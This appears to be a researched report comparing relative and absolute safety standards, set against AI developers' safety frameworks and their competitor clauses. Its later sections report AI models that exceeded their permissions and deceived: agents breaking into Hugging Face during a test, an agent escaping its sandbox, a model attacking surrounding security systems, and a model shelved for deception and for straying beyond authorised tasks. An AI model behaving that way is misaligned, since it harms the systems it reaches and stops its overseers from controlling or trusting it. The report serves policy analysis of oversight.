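# Relative and absolute safety standards in AI, and how widespread insecurity comes to be accepted

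## What is the difference between a relative and an absolute safety standard?

A safety standard sets how much risk a product may carry. An absolute standard requires the risk to stay below a fixed level, whatever anyone else does. A relative standard requires the risk to be no worse than that of a stated comparison, such as a competitor's product or last year's version of the same product. Aviation and rail regulators have used both kinds for decades. The safety rules that artificial intelligence (AI) companies have published since late 2023 also contain both.

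Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medicines gives 30 dangerous answers to 100,000 typical test questions. If the health ministry sets an absolute standard of at most 10 dangerous answers per 100,000, the chatbot fails. If the ministry instead sets a relative standard, requiring only that a new chatbot do no worse than the market leader, which gives 40 dangerous answers to the same questions, it passes. But if the market leader improved to 5 dangerous answers, a chatbot with 8 would meet the absolute standard and fail the relative one. The strictness of a relative standard therefore depends on how safe the product used for comparison is.

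### Baselines

A relative standard compares a system with a baseline, and much of the dispute about relative standards is about which baseline to use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, lists four baselines for AI models: human performance, the state of the world at a past date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The invented chatbot, with its 30 dangerous answers, could fare differently against each.

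| Baseline | Dangerous answers per 100,000 (invented) | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists answering the same questions | 5 | Fails |
| What patients could find online in early 2023 | 60 | Passes |
| The developer's previous model | 25 | Fails |
| A competitor's current model | 40 | Passes |

A baseline tied to a past date is fixed, so a relative standard that uses one behaves much like an absolute standard. "No worse than early 2023" works as a ceiling of 60 even if nobody has measured that level. A competitor's model is a moving baseline. If the competitor's next release gives 80 dangerous answers, the permitted level doubles from 40 to 80. Human performance is somewhere in between, since pharmacists who consult AI tools will not make the same mistakes that pharmacists made without them.

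The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described the trade-off between fixed and moving baselines in a June 2025 report. A fixed baseline gives consistency, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker protections, and it ignores threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline adapts to such changes but can drift. A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguishes a baseline without modern AI systems from one that already includes the most dangerous models available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Unless a developer specifies the baseline, its statement that its model adds little risk is close to meaningless.

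### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between a product's risk and the baseline's. The chatbot's marginal risk is 25 more dangerous answers if the baseline is pharmacists, and 10 fewer if it is the competitor.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the marginal risk from deliberate misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks. The expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The marginal risk is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. With invented figures, 10,000 attempts a year, a 2 percent success rate and $50,000 of harm per success give an expected harm of $10 million. If AI raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 2.5 percent, the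 expected harm rises to $15 million, so the marginal risk is $5 million.

Each of those inputs is hard to find for a rare catastrophe. Testers can count a chatbot's bad answers but not AI-assisted pandemics. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event happens less than once in a million trials, they would also need about three million trials without an occurrence. Williams and colleagues explain that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, the total amount. Catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and have little empirical record, but a comparison can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. For example, researchers can give the same laboratory-planning task to two groups, one with the model and one without, and see which does better. This shows whether the model helps without requiring an estimate of how many people would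 attempt an attack or how many would die.

Such a test cannot show whether the total is tolerable. It also has a further weakness, which is that a product can match its baseline while nobody knows how dangerous the baseline is. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) touch on this in *MARIA*, in their work on replacing existing processes with AI. They argue that comparing the old and new systems is often the only practical course, because the true outcomes are delayed, costly to learn or unknowable. But this applies to the old system as well, and many long-standing systems count as safe only by convention.

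### A relative standard: European rail

The best-known relative standard in engineering is the French rail principle GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). French law now uses a near-identical form, GAME, which replaces *aussi bon* with *équivalent*. Furlan and Schmidt (2011) explain in *Importance of interchangeability for urban guided transport equipment* that the rule requires the risk from a new metro or tram line to be "globally at least as good" as that of any comparable line already running. "Globally" refers to the system as a whole, so a builder can offset a weakness in one part with extra protection in another.

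The French regulator puts conditions on this freedom. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, does not let a builder count the benefit of drawing travellers off more dangerous roads, because that would lower the safety of future systems. A builder also may not use fewer accidents to individual pedestrians to offset a higher risk of derailments or fires. The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record and be of a comparable type, so a metro is compared with a metro and a tram with a tram. The builder must also take account of technical norms that have tightened since the reference system was built. Above all, matching a system with an unsatisfactory safety record is not enough to justify opening a new one.

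These conditions keep a relative standard from rewarding a bad comparison, and a state inspectorate enforces them. An AI developer that measures itself against a competitor chooses the comparison and judges the result itself. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline or aircraft maker persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

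French law has since extended GAME to driverless road transport, where there may be nothing to compare with. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) quotes the provision for that case, which lets a dedicated safety study replace the comparison. Railways use absolute standards alongside comparison. According to the trade magazine Global Railway Review, European rules set maximum rates for technical failures that could have critical or catastrophic consequences.

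### An absolute standard: aircraft systems

For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as a failure that is not expected during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The accompanying FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the limit on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. The limits for less severe failures are one in ten million for "hazardous" conditions and one in 100,000 for "major" ones. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe.

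The number is consistent with the legal wording. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At a rate of one in a billion per hour, any one catastrophic condition would be expected to occur 0.09 times.

British regulators derived the figure of one in a billion in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of such accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, which left one in ten million for all system faults together. It was impractical to check that all hazards combined stayed under this total, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the figure has not changed since.

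The leading example of an absolute standard began as an estimate of how dangerous flying was at the time, which was then fixed as a limit. It is absolute because no manufacturer's later conduct can change it. It is a limited guarantee, though, because the guidance does not have the force of law, and meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also says that the values are not accident-rate goals. Because the limit applies per flight hour, the yearly number of accidents can still rise as people fly more.

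### The vocabulary of AI safety rules

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computing power, so a model can drop out of it without changing.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first ones in late 2023, and by October 2025 Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations with one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on cyberattacks, and on AI systems that act autonomously. The frameworks were voluntary at first, though Anterola and colleagues note that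 laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them.

In a framework, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets one at the point where a model can automate cyber operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets". A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, monitoring what users do with it, or protecting the model itself against theft.

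A capability threshold resembles an absolute standard because it is a fixed point, but it measures what a model can do, and risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk. Crossing the threshold triggers a second judgement about whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release, and this judgement can include comparisons with other models. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do. The threshold itself can also include a comparison. Anterola and colleagues find that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold measures added harm against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's does not specify a comparison.

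Nobody outside the companies sets the acceptable level of risk for frontier AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents, whereas frontier developers decide what risk to accept using their own capability thresholds, which they apply in different ways.

### Ambient insecurity

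Ambient insecurity is a state in which security failures are so common that people treat them as normal. The idea conflates two claims that need different evidence.

Counting can settle the claim that failures are common. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat that as a lower bound and use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Insecurity is common even at the bottom of that range.

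The other claim is that people accept lower standards because insecurity is common. Counting incidents can't establish this causal claim, which requires evidence that people respond less strongly to a given failure because many others came before it. People may tolerate breaches for other reasons, such as every available supplier having had one, or prevention costing more than the damage. Low standards may also cause the failures, rather than result from them. And frequent disasters sometimes raise standards, as when cities wrote stricter building codes after they burned.

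Under a relative standard with a moving baseline, the permitted risk can rise without anyone's attitude changing. If the rule is "no worse than the competition" and the competition gets worse, the rule immediately permits more risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that comparing each new model with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. That argument depends on how the thresholds work, not on people becoming less worried. Whether customers, insurers or judges also become more tolerant can only be established by observation.

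The answers therefore have to come from several sources. What rules do developers have about competitors, and what have developers done when caution meant falling behind? If one developer lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level, does total risk really stay the same? Do standards set by comparison get weaker over time, or can they get stricter, as the French rail rules are meant to? Evidence that people tolerate insecurity includes the products engineers ship with known weaknesses, the reactions of customers and investors to data breaches, the terms of cyber insurance, and court rulings on reasonable care. Much of this evidence concerns data breaches, so how far does it apply to AI? And if comparison proves a poor guide, can anyone set a fixed limit for AI and hold developers to it?

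## What do AI developers' published rules say about competitors?

Nearly half of the AI developers with a published safety framework allow themselves to take competitors into account. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that compare their models with other developers' models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The other seven were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab.

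The six developers differ in how openly they do this. OpenAI has a competitor clause with written conditions, and Anthropic had one until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Microsoft and Amazon refer only to existing tools, not to competitors' safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta fall in between.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

These three companies published their frameworks in February 2025, and each uses the comparison to help decide whether a model is dangerous in the first place. Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift", meaning the extra ability it gives a user beyond currently available tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search. It does not specify whether a competitor's model counts as an existing tool.

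Neither company states that it would lower a safeguard because a rival had done so. But a baseline of currently available tools changes as rivals release new models. If a rival releases a model that helps people write malicious software, Microsoft could conclude, without relaxing any rule, that its own new model with the same ability adds little and does not need the stronger safeguards.

Meta takes this logic furthest. It sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the attack "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that can guide a novice through the same attack. The attack could happen with either model, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and Meta may well read it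 less literally. But the definition as written has no conditions like those OpenAI attaches to its clause, so Meta would not have to announce anything or stay safer than other developers.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, contained no comparison with competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025.

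In the September version, the company still writes that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. This is weaker than the deleted February line, in which the company reserved the right not to apply them. A company that believes its safeguards achieve little alone may still apply them.

The September version also lets Google DeepMind adjust how strongly it protects a model against theft if the model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, quotes an earlier wording that was stricter in one respect. In it, Google compared its models with widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", much as the French rail rule requires a reference system to have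 a good record. The September passage, as Williams and colleagues quote it, requires only that the other models be public and less secure. Google DeepMind therefore seems to have loosened this comparison in the same period that it dropped its most explicit competitor clause.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no clause about competitors. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added one under the heading "Marginal risk".

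Under the clause, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with the same kind of capability and without comparable safeguards. Any adjustment is subject to four requirements. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

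First it must "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred. Rumours about a rival's model would not be enough, and presumably the rival's own claims about its test scores wouldn't be either. The framework has no procedure for this step, and an outside company would have to establish both what the other model can do and how well its developer protects it.

OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Everything depends here on the word "meaningfully", for which OpenAI gives no figure. (Whether total risk can stay the same when one developer follows another down is a separate question from what the clause permits.)

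OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. Outsiders can check this requirement most easily, since using the competitor clause in secret would clearly breach it.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are. OpenAI says this is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival's stop 60. This requirement alone would let OpenAI go down to 61. If the rival then fell to 40, OpenAI could go down to 41. The requirement keeps OpenAI ahead of the least careful developer but sets no minimum level of protection, so any minimum has to come from the judgement about overall risk.

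These are the most demanding conditions any of the six companies has published for lowering its safeguards. But competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions in another way, which has fewer conditions. Before any High-capability model is released, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must consider, among other evidence, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which means other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those developers protect them. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

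In this ordinary review, OpenAI does not have to confirm anything rigorously or announce that a competitor's weak safeguards affected the result. The framework allows the group to treat those safeguards as a reason for more caution, because the world is already more dangerous, or for less, because OpenAI's own model adds little risk. A competitor's conduct could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without invoking its competitor clause.

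OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, has no such clause. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. The document also covers much smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI keeps both sets of rules in force, so a safeguard that it relaxed under the Preparedness Framework would still have to pass a test that does not mention competitors' safeguards. However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, which weakens this constraint.

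The competitor clause may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), dates back to 2023. OpenAI made the announcement because an unreleased model of its own had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another upcoming model, Astra, had shown signs of Critical cyber capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described stronger monitoring and isolation of its models and promised to "evolve" the framework, but did not mention the competitor clause.

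In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so by September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* declared Astra Critical under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practices for training. No replacement seems to have appeared since, so the April 2025 clause is apparently still in force.

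### Anthropic's policy before 2026

When Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, began in September 2023, it included a very narrow exception. Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

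In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this clause with a broader one, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. The new clause said Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that the extra risk from lowering them would be "small". The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent.

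Anthropic's clause carried different duties from OpenAI's. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it also committed to "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer". But it could loosen its restrictions before the rival had crossed the threshold, and the clause didn't require rigorous confirmation, as OpenAI's did. In 2023 Anthropic would have consulted the authorities about loosening its restrictions, whereas from 2024 it would lobby them for regulation after loosening them.

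### Version 3: two sets of safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Earlier versions required strict safeguards by default, but Anthropic could set them aside if a competitor was careless. Version 3.0 recommends the strictest safeguards and binds Anthropic to them only if its competitors are careful or far behind.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026 and appears to be current, lists four dangerous capabilities. For each, one column describes what Anthropic plans to do whatever other developers do, and another describes what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry column unilaterally.

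The difference is small for two of the four capabilities: AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry recommendations on both, but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry diverge at higher capability levels. For AI that could help a well-funded team create novel weapons, Anthropic plans to use protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, and to apply them to a wider set of uses. The existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, include automated filters on dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model. It recommends a considerably stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to misuse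 or steal such a model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security near level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan consists of security research projects, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. These measures may help a great deal, but Anthropic does not promise that they will be enough to make the argument it recommends for the industry.

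### The three scenarios in Appendix A

An appendix to the policy lists three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates extra duties for Anthropic. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is plausibly one of the reasons.

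In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival that catches up can end the delay even if the safety work is unfinished.

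The second scenario, in which competitors have strong safety measures, applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. This standard is relative, but it applies only if the competitors are themselves safe.

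The third, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", applies when a competitor has introduced a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything. This does not require a highly capable model, so it could apply today.

This list omits a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Neither scenario that requires delay applies to such a race, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are safe. Yet Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. But any company is free to pause without a policy, so a policy adds something only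 if it requires the company to pause.

The appendix also differs from OpenAI's clause in what the developer must establish about its competitors. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor is careless before it may lower its safeguards, so if it can't find out, the safeguards stay up. Anthropic's strictest duties begin only when it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, or clear evidence that they are behind, so if it can't find out, those duties do not apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. That uncertainty could be normal, since developers keep much about their models and safeguards secret.

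The commitments in Anthropic's own column do not weaken when a competitor gets worse, whereas the minimum standard in OpenAI's clause does. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers do. It also continues to measure absolute risk, and must publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

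If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected the decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument from marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly, although all the approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

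### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

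This argument differs from the one behind the 2024 clause, and a reader could accept either without the other. In 2024, Anthropic reasoned that lowering its safeguards would add little risk when a rival's model was already dangerous. Now it reasons that holding back could increase risk. The older argument applies only if a dangerous competing model exists or is about to, and it doesn't support building a more capable one. The newer argument can justify staying at the frontier, but only if Anthropic's presence there makes the outcome better.

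When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competitors. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

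Anthropic could have kept the old structure by making the later levels easy to meet, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That seems right, and admitting the problem openly is better than keeping a standard that demands little. But being unable to build the required safeguards does not by itself explain why the commitment had to be dropped, because under the old policy a company in that position would have stopped. A company can always stop, though it may lose a great deal by doing so. The reason not to stop is the argument about competitors, so the case for dropping the commitment depends mostly on that argument.

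### Did Anthropic break a commitment?

The charge that it did rests on the text of the earlier policy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3 contains no general commitment of this kind. Anyone who trusted Anthropic because it had promised to stop, whether an employee, a customer or a legislator, can no longer rely on that promise.

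In its defence, Anthropic can point out that it always called the policy a living document, that it published the change and its reasons, and that it made the change before reaching the levels at which the old rules would have been hardest to meet. Since October 2024, it had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless. Anthropic does not use this clause in its defence. It now describes the old policy as binding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which leaves out the clause and makes the old commitment sound more absolute than it was.

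It is probably fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the pledge than that it broke it, since nothing in the published record of the rewrite shows that it trained or deployed a model in violation of the rules then in force. The difference matters less to someone deciding how far to rely on such a promise. Anthropic dropped the pledge as it approached the levels where keeping it might have become expensive, and it could do so with the approval of its own board. Developers could drop any voluntary framework described here in the same way, including the parts that are now stricter than before.

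The table lists the latest wording covered above for each company, with Anthropic's former clause for comparison.

| Developer and version | Baseline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's High or Critical model with weaker safeguards | Confirm the facts; no meaningful rise in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge overall risk; press the US government to regulate; stay more conservative than the other developer |
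| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Competitors' progress and safety measures | Duty to delay only if Anthropic leads clearly or all close competitors are safe; board and trust must approve if marginal risk is a major argument |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Capabilities not meaningfully different; applies to security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Every other way to carry out the attack | None stated |
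| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools, including open-weights models | None stated |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | None stated |

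## How have AI developers acted when safety work meant falling behind?

OpenAI shortened its safety tests in 2025 while racing its competitors, according to people familiar with the testing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their most capable models without waiting for the other to do the same. A fixed threshold, a comparison with competitors or an outside shock could explain any of these decisions. The record is mostly the companies' own statements and often fits more than one explanation.

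### Shorter safety tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing a new model from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which also quotes a current tester calling the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter. They also said that the tests were less thorough and that OpenAI was spending less time and money on reducing the risks.

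OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had updated the framework a few days after the story appeared, and that update introduced its competitor clause.

Automation could explain part of the change, since a short test isn't necessarily weak, but it doesn't explain why the tests became less thorough. If the eight people were right, competition lowered the level of care even though no written rule required matching competitors. OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken its own rules, because it had not promised a minimum testing period. The clause would not have covered a decision like this.

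### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

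On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

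OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring alone needed roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, did not slow down with it. On August 14, four days before OpenAI described these pauses, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its own report made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If OpenAI had wanted only to match Anthropic's caution, it would have had little reason to pause.

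The slowdown was fairly short, though. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause. On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

Much of OpenAI's published evidence for this judgement compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where users tried to talk the model out of its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

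These are large improvements. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate it required of a Critical model, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5 percent is enough. Other layers of protection may stop much of what the model does not refuse. A fixed capability threshold led to the review, but much of the public case for passing the model relied on a relative standard, a comparison with OpenAI's previous model.

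### The shelved model

OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

On September 28 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's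 newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI holds itself to an internal standard even when that means not releasing a product. The stated reason was a test result, and competitors' behaviour does not seem to have influenced the decision. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published the pass mark, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved enough or OpenAI changed the standard. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them and goes beyond its instructions.

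### Did the thresholds bind, or did the incident?

OpenAI may have slowed down in 2026 because a model reached a dangerous level, which would mean its thresholds worked. Or it may have been reacting to an embarrassing incident and to the threat of lawsuits and new laws.

The dates partly separate the effects of the incident from those of the threshold. OpenAI says the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident and was needed to harden its training systems. The threshold better explains what it did after August 7: monitoring every use of Astra with tools, applying its strictest security rules to work on the model, and delaying and restricting the release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* also reports that in June, before the incident, OpenAI tightened its controls as its models approached the highest threshold for biology.

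Still, the incident may have changed how OpenAI applied the threshold. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. People who have just made that mistake will be slower to rule out a Critical capability in the next model.

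The threshold was also less rigid than it appeared. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes "development halts" among its controls for the Critical level. In August OpenAI halted some of Astra's development and continued the parts that met its new security requirements. It could argue that these requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, but it was writing them while applying them, and it judged for itself whether they were met.

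California sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, after the pauses and the shelving, so the suit cannot have caused either, though fear of such a suit could have. OpenAI was also under other pressures. An August 10 article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), a member of the US Congress, describes a wave of security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and a growing effort to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

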